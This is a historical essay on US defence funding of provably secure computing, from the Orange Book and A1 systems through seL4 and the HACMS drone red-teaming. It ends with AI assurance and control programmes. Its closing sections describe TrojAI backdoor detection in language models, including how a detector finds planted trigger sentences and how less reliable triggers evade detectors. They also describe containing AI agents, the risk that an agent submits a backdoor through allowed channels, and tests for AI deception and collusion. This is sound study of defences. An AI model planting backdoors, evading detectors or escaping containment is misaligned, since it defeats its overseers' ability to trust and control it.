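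The Air Force's leaders never fully supported Schell's programme, and its funding collapsed in 1976. Stephen Walker, who had worked for the NSA and DARPA, revived the effort from the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. The earlier plan was to pay contractors for special military systems. Walker wanted ordinary computer makers to build security into products they would sell to anyone, and a government laboratory to grade those products.

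The NSA was the obvious place for the laboratory, but Walker doubted that it could do the job. The agency was used to giving a contractor's staff security clearances and telling them exactly what to build. It barred the computer security researchers it funded from naming it as their sponsor. Many of these researchers were academics who needed to publish, and some asked why anyone should keep a system secret after proving it secure.

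Early in 1980, Walker began circulating a proposal for a laboratory that would serve the whole government, funded by the Commerce and Defense Departments. He suggested that NBS, which had run the DES competition, could house it. In August he explained the idea to Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA. Inman pounded his desk and shouted, "I will never let that happen." He then calmed down, offered to support a centre inside the NSA, and agreed that it should not operate like the agency's communications security branch. Walker did not know that Inman had already settled on this arrangement with Walker's boss.

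The centre opened in 1981 with Schell as its deputy director, and a 1982 directive called it "a separate and unique entity within the NSA". But the NSA merged its computer security and communications security work in 1985, and by 1990 it had absorbed the centre's research and evaluation.

A civilian laboratory would have faced the same shortage of experts, the same cost of proofs and the same export laws, though it might have paid more attention to banks and other commercial customers.

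### The Orange Book

The centre published its criteria, the Orange Book, in August 1983, and the Defense Department made them an official standard in 1985. Each class includes the requirements of the classes below it. Lipner counts the evaluations the centre completed from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations for new versions of a product.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
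| D | None (the product failed to meet any higher class) | – |
| C1 | Users can control who has access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system holds each user accountable and keeps a log of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry classification labels, and the system enforces the military access rules | 28 |
| B2 | The design follows a formal model of security, and the maker looks for covert channels | 6 |
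| B3 | The security code meets the conditions for a reference monitor | 5 |
| A1 | The maker proves that a formal specification of the design is consistent with the model | 4 |

Classes C2 and B1 account for 60 of the 76 evaluations. The centre's staff had expected companies to earn a C2 quickly, add labels to reach B1, which insiders called "training wheels", and then start the serious work of building systems for B2 and above. In fifteen years, the centre completed only fifteen evaluations at those higher levels.

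Even A1 required proof only of the design, so programmers could still make mistakes when they turned it into code. Drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, which would have required proof of the code, but the final version omitted it because nobody could yet prove the code of a whole system.

MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a 1987 estimate that a highly trained specialist could verify 2 to 6 lines of code per working day, and that there were fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, SCOMP's kernel alone would have taken one person 7 to 20 years to verify.

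Earlier projects had also given reason for caution. SRI, a research institute in California, began its Provably Secure Operating System in 1973 and produced a 400-page specification. In 1980 its designers suggested that the "P" might stand for "potentially". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified between 35 and 40 per cent of a kernel and never finished the rest. While both projects were under way, in late 1976, the Pentagon awarded a contract for a military network, Autodin II, that required formal verification. The Pentagon did not adequately define the requirement, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification". It cancelled the network in 1982.

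Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had developed one of the leading automated provers, called proof of the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". They were especially worried about projects in which one team wrote the specification and another wrote the code. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proving the code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that trying to prove a design was a good way to find its flaws. He also noted that by the time anyone had finished evaluating a product, the company would be three or four versions ahead.

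The experience of the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, supported both sides. In one early project, the specification and the code were "in a race to finish, and code won". The mathematicians derived the specification from the finished program, so their work could hardly guide its design. The company did better with Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network. It trained the programmers in the formal notation and made the proof team review the code, and the reviewers found problems early.

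Blacker still took from 1984 to 1991 to earn its A1 rating, including five years of evaluation. The team typically rewrote a specification about three times before they could prove it. The proof left out Blacker's encryption functions because the team judged that specifying both kinds of security at once was beyond the state of the art. Permission to publish a 1988 conference paper about the work was withdrawn, so other builders could not read these lessons until 1992.

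### Why so few customers bought A1 systems

Honeywell's SCOMP earned the first A1 rating in 1985. The company sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with a B3. Honeywell decided to aim for B3 and stop the formal work.

Government buyers repeatedly said they needed provably secure computers. But according to a Honeywell manager, they would issue requests for proposals that implied strong security and then waive or weaken the requirements. Officials with limited budgets had good reasons to do so, because a highly graded system cost more and was usually out of date by the time it passed evaluation. Small sales then kept the price high. The Air Force had overcome this problem with integrated circuits by ordering large numbers for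 a missile, but the Pentagon mostly left companies to pay for developing secure computers in the hope of later orders.

Some of the delay came from the evaluation process. The Orange Book contained wording that its own writers often interpreted differently, so evaluators began to treat each ruling on a disputed phrase as a precedent. A ruling could take from weeks to years and usually added a requirement, a pattern insiders called "criteria creep". A 1988 entry in an online forum for evaluators and companies defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

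Evaluators also demanded extensive design documents for low-grade systems, and companies wrote these only to satisfy the evaluators. Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist, admitted that some companies abandoned products because the hardware became obsolete during evaluation.

The simple grades were meant to help purchasing officers, but they also caused problems. After Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, earned a B2, one officer refused to let the Air Force require that grade because only one product qualified, which the officer considered anticompetitive. Other buyers insisted on A1 systems for rooms where everyone already had clearance for almost everything on the machine. One demanded an A2, a class that did not exist, so that the system would not become obsolete.

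The centre did not set much of an example. Schaefer recalls that it was impossible to persuade the director and most of the office chiefs to use any of the commercial products the centre had approved. Users found the stronger systems confusing, and apparently so did the people who graded them.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation was one of the largest computer makers of the 1980s, and its VAX security kernel came closest to being an A1 system for a broad market. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, explains that Digital first considered a kernel with an added layer that imitated VMS, the company's standard operating system. This layer would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to update it whenever VMS changed, which was too expensive for the limited A1 market. The product would also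 have been slower than VMS and would probably have faced export controls, so it could not have replaced the standard system.

Digital instead built a virtual machine monitor, a program that divides one computer into several simulated ones. Each simulated computer ran an ordinary operating system at its own security level, and the kernel kept them apart. If an attacker took over one completely, the others would still be safe, except for any disks they shared with it. The kernel worked well enough that its own developers used it, with about 40 people logged in on a typical day. They kept the development machine in a locked room inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network, so that nobody could plant a backdoor.

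Digital began the project in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full trials with outside users started only in late 1989. By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The system did not support Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and it was built for time-sharing when customers were moving to workstations. Digital cancelled it in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, said cancelling it was a better business decision than living with an unprofitable product. Some of the engineers thought there were enough potential customers.

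Export controls shrank the market further. The State Department restricted exports of operating systems graded B3 or A1 so tightly that Digital expected to lose sales even to close NATO allies, whose armed forces had the same need for multilevel machines as the Pentagon. The government did not want foreign experts to examine the systems in detail, and it feared that adversaries with secure computers would be harder to spy on. Earning a high grade therefore meant losing some of the customers who might have paid for the work. Lipner's account suggests that the controls were only part of the reason Digital cancelled its project, and lifting them would not have fixed the problem of outdated hardware.

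### Endorsement and the proof tools

An A1 proof had to use software that the centre had endorsed. It endorsed three sets of tools, from the University of Texas, SRI and the System Development Corporation, which government money had helped to create. Endorsement meant that the developers had to convert their tools to run on Multics, which the centre used, just as other computer users were moving to machines of their own. The conversion took a great deal of work and did not improve the tools.

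Endorsed tools also became subject to export controls, which classed some automatic theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment. Walker complained that the NSA had used up everyone's energy on the conversions and then restricted who could see or use the results.

Walker had by then founded a computer security company, so he was not a neutral witness. But his complaint is plausible. The tools were slow, hard to use and unable to handle some complex specifications, and the SCOMP team had to do much of its analysis by hand. A larger group of users might have found these faults sooner and helped to fix them.

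### Banks and the Common Criteria

Walker's plan depended on selling the same secure products to civilians. Banks were the obvious customers, but they cared more about integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes to data, than about confidentiality, the military's main concern. For example, a bank worries much more about a clerk altering an account balance than about a clerk seeing it.

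The two rules of the Bell–LaPadula model do not prevent such changes. They forbid writing down and allow writing up, so on their own they would let an Unclassified program overwrite a Top Secret file. A separate model of integrity existed, and Digital included it in the VAX kernel, but the Orange Book focused mainly on confidentiality. Banks also had no equivalent of military clearances, and they did not expect attackers as capable as a foreign intelligence service. The controls in class C2 were enough for most of them.

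The internet made the military model even harder to apply outside the military. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) includes a statement by Steven Bellovin, a security researcher who once tried to build such a system at AT&T. Bellovin asks how the model would protect an online shop's customers. The shop must keep each customer's data from all the others, so it would need a separate compartment for everyone on the planet, and its billing system would need exemptions to read across them. After the Internet Worm, a self-copying program, spread across the network in 1988, Bellovin also reread the Orange Book and concluded that nothing in it would have stopped the worm.

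Foreign governments also objected that the NSA's centre evaluated only American companies' products, so European countries set up their own evaluation schemes. These schemes graded a product's functions separately from the evidence that those functions worked, so a simple device could earn a high assurance grade for doing one thing reliably. Under the Orange Book, a high assurance grade also required a long list of features, which made it harder to prove the product secure.

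The international Common Criteria, which largely followed the European approach, had replaced both sets of rules by the end of the 1990s. Schaefer still prefers the Orange Book's single scale, because buyers cannot easily compare products evaluated against many slightly different sets of requirements.

The new system did not solve the main problem. By the early 2000s, evaluated products clearly stood up to real attacks no better than unevaluated ones. The participating governments eventually decided that examining design documents in detail had brought no benefit. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and limited itself to narrow tests of particular features.

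### What the programme achieved

The effort had much more success with basic security. A 1987 policy required government agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". The centre completed only 20 evaluations of all classes from 1984 to 1990, but 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995.

Most companies submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, so civilian customers got the same individual accounts, file permissions and security logs as the government. Companies could add these features to existing products at a moderate cost, and civilians had some use for them. Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added them anyway. A C2 rating could cover less than a buyer might assume. In 1996, the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and a disabled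 floppy disk drive.

The programme also trained people whose ideas remained in use after its products were gone. Lipner later led Microsoft's work on writing secure software. The VAX kernel had a strict layered structure, and he believes he probably encouraged the Windows team to adopt one too. Windows has since used a form of the integrity model to protect its system files. Engineers also began using formal verification for safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls, and the seL4 project later verified a kernel's actual code.

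Participants still disagree about the main cause of the failure. Schaefer blames slow, overcautious evaluations for driving companies away. Karger and Schell (2002) argued that Multics had been more secure than the systems on sale thirty years later. They may well have been right, but a more secure product can still fail if nobody wants to use it. Lipner concluded that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it drew researchers and companies into work on military access rules and documents that customers did not value.

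Falling computer prices may best explain why even the military did not buy provably secure computers. The main purpose of a multilevel system was to avoid giving each person a separate machine for each level of secrecy. The Anderson panel predicted in 1972 that computers would become "effectively free", but it thought people would still need secure systems to share data. Once a second computer cost less than one with a high security rating, an office could keep its secrets apart by putting two machines on a desk, without having to prove that the software was secure.

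Lipner told Neumann that the VAX kernel's source code and detailed design documents seem to be long gone, and he suspects the same is true of similar projects. A few conference papers and some patents survive, but they contain little detail about how Digital built the system.

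## Why did later military programmes in formal verification do better?

Defence agencies returned to formal verification in the 2000s with narrower aims. They paid researchers to show that proof could work on one small program, and later on a drone and a helicopter, rather than asking companies to sell provably secure computers. The researchers proved facts about the code itself, whereas A1 had required proofs only about the design, and they published most of what they made. They also faced an easier test than the A1 companies, because they had to convince a sponsor but did not have to find customers.

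### Tokeneer

Tokeneer was an NSA demonstration system for guarding a room of secure workstations. A visitor put a smart card into a reader at the door, and the system compared the fingerprint data on the card with the visitor's finger. The NSA hired Praxis High Integrity Systems, a British company, to rebuild the software that controlled the door. The work had to meet level 5 of the Common Criteria's seven assurance levels. Most of the industry considered that level too expensive, and the NSA wanted to measure the real cost.

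Praxis wrote a 100-page specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and set out to prove that it had the required security properties. It then wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language in which each statement has only one meaning. Software tools helped prove that the program would never make certain errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and that it obeyed some of the security properties. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reported that the project took 260 person-days and produced 9,939 lines of core code, or 38 lines a day. An independent company simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks, and the only faults it found within the project's scope were two omissions from the user manual.

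In 2008 the NSA let Praxis publish everything, including the specifications, code and proofs. Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) presented the project as a way to write code with "zero defects". Spinellis read a small part of the program for *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) and was not impressed. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) reports that outside scrutiny and better tools had revealed five defects in the core by 2011, of which two were harmless and three could have weakened security.

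That is about one defect per 2,000 lines, which is very good. The project had a fixed time limit, and Praxis had not proved all the security properties by the end. Finishing those proofs would have exposed one of the three serious defects. Outsiders were able to correct the record only because they had the code.

### The seL4 kernel

A microkernel is the smallest part of an operating system that must have full control of the hardware. It shares out memory and processor time, and lets programs exchange messages only through channels the system's designers have allowed. Everything else, including file storage and networking, runs outside it as ordinary programs. Such a kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for Linux (Heiser, 2020, *The seL4 Microkernel*).

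Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre that depended on government funding, completed the first proof of the seL4 kernel in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, says the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

The main result is a chain of refinements. If B( ) means the set of everything that a system could possibly do, the team proved that

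B(C code) ⊆ B(detailed design) ⊆ B(specification)

The code can therefore do only what the specification allows. If the specification never lets one program overwrite another's memory without permission, the code never will either. Later work extended the proof to the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, which translates C into machine code. Further proofs showed that seL4 enforces its access rules, and that engineers can configure it to stop programs from passing information to one another.

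These results depend on assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) assumed that the hardware, start-up code, hand-written assembly code and cache management were correct. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors that lets one program infer another's secrets from small differences in timing. A proof that assumes the hardware is correct does not protect against it.

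*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and 11 more to prove correct. The team spent another nine on tools and methods. At 220 working days a year, proving 7,500 lines in 11 person-years works out to about three lines a day, which is no better than the 1987 estimate of 2 to 6. The seL4 team succeeded because they picked a small enough target and had funding for long enough to finish it.

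The verified kernel was only slightly slower than a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles to send a message between programs, compared with 206. In July 2014 NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics released the kernel and its proofs as open source.

### The quadcopter and the helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017 and tried to make whole vehicles resistant to hacking. Its aircraft team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter, which any researcher in the programme could study, and then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

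A "red team" of professional hackers attacked the vehicles once at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. The team had the source code and all the design documents, and typically six weeks to use them. The table combines results from Fisher and colleagues with those in Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

| Stage | Main change to the aircraft | Attackers' position | Result |
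|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Outside the aircraft | They took over the quadcopter in flight and broke into the helicopter's software within an hour |
| Phase 1 | Safer code for the quadcopter | Outside | They failed to break into the quadcopter |
| Phase 2 | seL4 kept critical software apart from a camera program running on Linux | Full control of the Linux part | They destroyed the camera program but could not affect the flight |
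| Phase 3 | More new code, and a verified "geofence" to keep the aircraft inside a set area | A malicious USB device and corrupted camera software on board the helicopter | Both attacks failed |

DARPA (2025) reports that in one later test the red team attacked the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed again. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group built seL4, reported that they all failed.

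The engineers did not prove everything about these aircraft. By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code, much of it in Ivory, a new language that prevents common memory errors but offers a much weaker guarantee than seL4's. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because its hardware required it. The team accepted this because a second computer, running seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

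The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), called the security of the vehicles unprecedented but listed remaining faults. An aircraft could leave its geofenced area, and attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. In both cases, the specification did not match what the designers wanted. DARPA had also left many aspects of communications security out of the programme, and the final vehicles had weaknesses there. Some engineers who were new to the tools thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

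### What had changed since the 1980s

The later systems were easier to specify. Unlike a shared A1 computer, a drone has a fixed set of programs, and its designers know in advance which of them need to communicate. They could also write the code and the proof together, which is much easier than proving an existing program correct.

Computers took over more of the routine reasoning, even though the seL4 proof was mostly manual. Many questions about programs reduce to whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. To check that a program never reads past the end of a list, for example, a tool generates a formula that can be satisfied if and only if some input causes that error. If a program called a SAT solver shows that no combination of values satisfies the formula, the error is impossible. Fisher and colleagues cite a test in which the best solver of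 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine.

Rockwell Collins, an avionics company that later worked on HACMS, used this kind of automation on an experimental encryption device for the NSA. *High Confidence Software and Systems*, a 2011 issue of the NSA magazine *The Next Wave*, reports that the company proved about 840 properties of the device's databases in seven months. People had to write only 140 of them, and a tool generated the rest.

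Civilian companies also had their own reasons to pay for verification. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million, and chip makers began to prove their arithmetic circuits correct. Rockwell Collins checked 563 properties of a cockpit display system for airliners and found 98 errors in early versions of the design. Amazon's cloud engineers started checking designs by computer because testing missed rare combinations of events, which occur constantly in a system as large as Amazon's. Facebook built a weaker but much faster tool that could examine a change to its phone apps in under ten minutes.

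Users needed proof tools that they could get and adapt. The A1 tools had been hard to obtain, but by the 2010s anyone could download Isabelle and many other provers, and users who found faults in these provers could help fix them.

### How much credit defence money deserves

Much of the essential work was civilian, and much of it was done outside the United States. The Australian government was the main funder of seL4. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies, came from INRIA, the French national computing institute. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, write that these two projects were crucial to the agency's decision to fund HACMS. Isabelle came from universities in Cambridge and Munich, and Z from Oxford.

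Military agencies still funded work throughout this history. The Pentagon commissioned Ada, and Britain's defence ministry sponsored the first version of SPARK. The US Navy helped fund Boyer and Moore's prover. AMD used that prover's successor to check its division circuits after Intel's mistake. The Air Force's research office in Asia paid for some of the later verification work around seL4. Andronick and Klein summarise this work in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*.

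DARPA combined new methods that others had created, put them on real aircraft and paid skilled attackers to try to defeat them. Few civilian funders would have done this, and it produced much better evidence than a certificate. seL4 would still exist without DARPA, but far fewer engineers would have had reason to believe that it could protect a helicopter.

It is less clear that the programme created a market. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would begin to require proofs, and that suppliers would then use their new skills on insulin pumps and pacemakers. In its last phase, HACMS studied how its tools might help with military robots, trucks, ships' control systems and satellites. Each study produced a report, and some included a demonstration, but this work was not comparable to the Air Force's orders for integrated circuits.

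### Cheaper proofs

DARPA has since concentrated on the shortage of experts. In 2023 it invited proposals for PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), which aims to let ordinary programmers produce and maintain verified software. Maintenance matters because a small change to a program can break its proof. The seL4 developers accept a change only once the proofs work again, and Heiser reports that those proofs have grown to well over a million lines. PROVERS funds tools that repair broken proofs automatically and explain failures in terms a programmer can understand. A related programme, TRACTOR, uses AI and program analysis to translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

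AI has changed the economics of verification more than any of these programmes. By late 2026, AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs, including proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Verification suits them unusually well because nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof. If an AI system makes a mistake, the checker rejects the step and the system can try again. The first seL4 proof needed about 27 lines for every line of code, and AI can take over writing them. It could also update a proof for each new version of a product, so customers would no longer receive evidence that was years out of date.

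People still have to check what the AI has proved, because it might weaken the specification or add an assumption that makes the proof easier to finish. The proof checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Less expensive proofs also do not guarantee buyers, as the makers of A1 systems found.

### What nobody can specify

A compiler's specification can be short, because a compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source program specifies. A kernel needs a much longer specification, but its designers can write one because they decide what the kernel is for. Lee (2018), in *Trustworthy Computing at APL*, judged that completely specifying correct behaviour was beyond the technology of the time for software as large as most operating systems and applications.

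Besides size, another difficulty is deciding what a program should be allowed to do. *Detecting Malice in Commodity Software*, a presentation on finding malicious phone apps, compares a map with a sudoku game. Both might read the phone's location and use the network, which is normal for the map but suspicious for the game. A tool can prove that an app never sends the user's location anywhere, but a person has to decide whether the app should be allowed to send it.

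A large language model has no single purpose that would settle such questions. Whether it should answer a chemistry question may depend on facts about the user that the model never receives. Researchers can prove narrow statements about smaller neural networks, for example that no slight change in brightness will alter how a network classifies a particular photograph. Such a statement doesn't cover other photographs, and it is far from a specification of good conduct.

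Proof is much more useful for containing an AI agent. In the second phase of HACMS, the attackers controlled everything in the Linux part of the quadcopter and still could not get out of it. An engineer could run an agent's programs in the same kind of compartment, although the hardware in a data centre is far more complicated than a drone's. The kernel would block every channel the engineer had not allowed. It would not check what the agent sent through the allowed channels, so an agent with permission to submit software could still submit a backdoor.

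## Are defence and intelligence agencies early adopters of AI control tools?

American defence and intelligence agencies began paying for research on AI control tools in the 2010s, but they have been slower to buy the tools. Most publicly recorded purchases are trials or small contracts, and there is little public evidence of how the armed forces use the tools in operations. AI developers and software companies usually had working versions before the agencies did.

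Research funding is a weaker commitment than a purchase. When the Air Force chose integrated circuits for the Minuteman II, it had to make them work in a missile, but an agency that funds a university team to detect hidden faults in AI systems can publish the results and never use them.

### TrojAI

IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019. The agency wanted software that could detect a backdoor (a deliberately planted fault) in a finished model. Anyone inspecting the model would have no access to its training data, as is usual for an agency that buys or downloads a model. Academics had demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017, but few people were working on defences.

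*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme tested software for detecting faults planted in AI models. NIST built 19,264 models and planted faults in about half of them. In each round it published some models for practice and kept the others secret. Research teams submitted their detection software, NIST ran it on the secret models on machines cut off from the internet, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Outside teams could also enter.

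The main score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen faulty model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An earlier measure carried a heavy penalty for confident wrong answers, so teams spent their time making the stated probabilities less extreme instead of improving detection.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's internal numbers. It is fast and works well on small models, but the traces of a fault become too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a hidden fault. It needs much more computing power but was probably the more successful method. The table shows its best scores.

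| Rounds | What the models did | Secret test models per round | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 – February 2021 (four) | Classified images | 100–288 | 0.91–0.93 |
| March and April 2021 | Judged whether a text was positive or negative | 480–504 | 0.94–0.95 |
| May 2021 – January 2022 (three) | Found names, answered questions and did other language tasks | 360–420 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 and February 2023 | Located objects in images | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 |
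| September 2022 | Classified images | 216 | 0.86 |
| July and August 2023 | Moved through simple simulated worlds | 238–296 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detected malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detected hackers' network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 |

A team at Purdue University built one of the detectors that had a perfect score on language models. Many planted faults make a model reply with a fixed sentence, and once the first word of that sentence appears, the rest tends to follow, whatever the user asked. The detector starts the model's answers to a set of ordinary questions with each word in its vocabulary in turn. If the model continues with the same text for all the questions, it probably contains a planted sentence. The detector can expose a fault this way without finding the trigger. In a larger trial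 on 125 language models, it averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. But it would have little to search for if the fault made a model write insecure code, because there would be no fixed sentence.

The perfect scores also depended on easy targets. There were only twelve secret models, and every planted fault had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later tried the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on models whose faults worked less often, and the worst did little better than guessing. An attacker might well accept a less reliable fault in a model that thousands of people use, since some users would still trigger it. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker faults had reduced the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so the problem may be worse in large language models.

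IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover repair as well, because throwing away an expensive model is wasteful. If *A* is how often the trigger works and *P* is the model's performance on ordinary tasks, the score for repairing a faulty model is

fidelity = (A before − A after) / A before × (P after / P before)

A repair that cut the trigger's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and kept 95 per cent of ordinary performance would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The best method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94, while the best for language models scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 for an entry listed under the name of NIST's sample program.

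The programme ended with several problems unsolved. Nobody could be sure of removing a fault completely. Clean models had "natural" faults, such as associating cows with grass, which set off false alarms and could be exploited by an attacker. Methods developed for images needed a lot of work before they suited language. The largest models tested had about 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the programme did not test AI agents. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase.

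TrojAI is still the best evidence that an intelligence agency can be early. IARPA paid for large blind tests before there was much commercial demand for them, and it published the practice models and the disappointing results. The programme's manager told SIGNAL Media that the teams had produced more than 150 publications and that Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not in the programme, had used the data. So far, though, the programme has advanced research on detectors without producing one that an agency could rely on for a frontier model.

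### DARPA's assurance programmes

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. GARD dealt with inputs that fool a model whose training was not tampered with, such as the altered stop sign described in DARPA (2019).

GARD's researchers built a public testbed called Armory, where anyone could try a defence against known attacks. According to DARPA (2021), Armory used a software library from outside the programme. IBM had released it in 2018. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA deploys cutting edge technology to shield military AI* (2024) reported that some of GARD's new algorithms came from work with Google researchers. GARD's manager told MeriTalk that cryptographers had "embraced transparency" and that their technology had improved because outsiders could attack it. The NSA had taken a long time to accept that argument.

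GARD was due to finish in fiscal 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. But the manager of a later programme, SABER, said there was no well-developed way to find weaknesses in AI systems already on the battlefield, according to DARPA. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* acknowledges that the security risks of these systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers had mostly tested attacks in simulations or tidy physical settings. SABER is meant to create an exemplary red team. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* describes its targets as autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. The armed forces were therefore close to fielding such machines before they had a good way to test them against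 attacks.

The Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme aims to find out whether mathematics can predict what a model will do well. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a copy of the official notice, describes the goal as assessing capabilities without access to the model's internals. This suits a customer who uses a model through a company's online service and never sees its internal numbers. The research institute SRI received an AIQ contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The software company Kitware received another, worth $3.7 million, to test the results, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

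DARPA's broadest programme is AI Forge, which it runs with the National Science Foundation and in close collaboration with CAISI. In January 2026 it brought together eight frontier AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists the fifteen research challenges that resulted, which cover interpretability, control and resistance to attack. University teams can get $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year. GovSignals' undated page *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

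DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, because every frontier developer needs some of what is on the list, including secure sandboxes for agents, ways to stop an agent mid-task, and tests that still work when a model recognises them as tests. OpenAI had a serious problem with sandboxing a month after the list was published.

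Other items are more distinctly military. DARPA wants sandboxes that stop an agent from leaking information between classification levels. This is an old problem in multilevel security, and an agent that reads Secret files and writes unclassified ones will have the same trouble as the print spooler. DARPA also wants models that can keep learning from new data in battle. An enemy could slowly corrupt such a model through that data, but the report holds that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure, though a more cautious buyer might have asked whether to permit it at all.

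Several smaller programmes also deal with control. DICE, which DARPA opened to proposals in 2026, is about groups of agents that coordinate without a central controller and must carry out long missions while ["remaining under human control"](G2Xchange's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026)). CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, whose steps people can check more easily, and DARPA expects its teams to produce open-source software (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*). A grants blog, Granted's *DARPA & Defense* (2026), describes a call, worth up to $1.8 million, for small companies to build a simulated auction to test whether AI agents deceive people or collude.

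### What the armed forces have bought

In 2022 the Pentagon's AI centre, which soon became part of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, approved 79 companies to sell it AI testing services, with orders capped at $249 million. In 2024 that office hired Scale AI to develop a way of testing large language models for military use. It also paid for a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three models that summarised medical notes or gave medical advice. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases.

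The clearest example of a defence agency buying monitoring tools is the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. The Navy uses underwater drones to look for mines, and the models that recognise mines on sonar need updating when the drones meet a new kind of seabed. By 2023 the unit had given prototype contracts to five companies. Two of them, Arize and Fiddler, sell software that checks whether a model's accuracy is slipping. The unit reported that the time to update a model fell from six months to a few days. The Navy was a useful customer for these companies, but not their first. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes Arize's business as a fairly even mix of government and commercial clients.

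German also describes a kind of containment that intelligence agencies need unusually badly. An assistant trained on all of an agency's files might tell an analyst working on Iraq the names of spies in China. Some suppliers therefore keep secrets out of the model's training data and store them in separate libraries. When the analyst asks a question, the system searches only the libraries that person is allowed to read, and gives the relevant passages to the model for that one answer. Law firms and drug companies have a milder form of the same problem, so this military requirement could easily spread.

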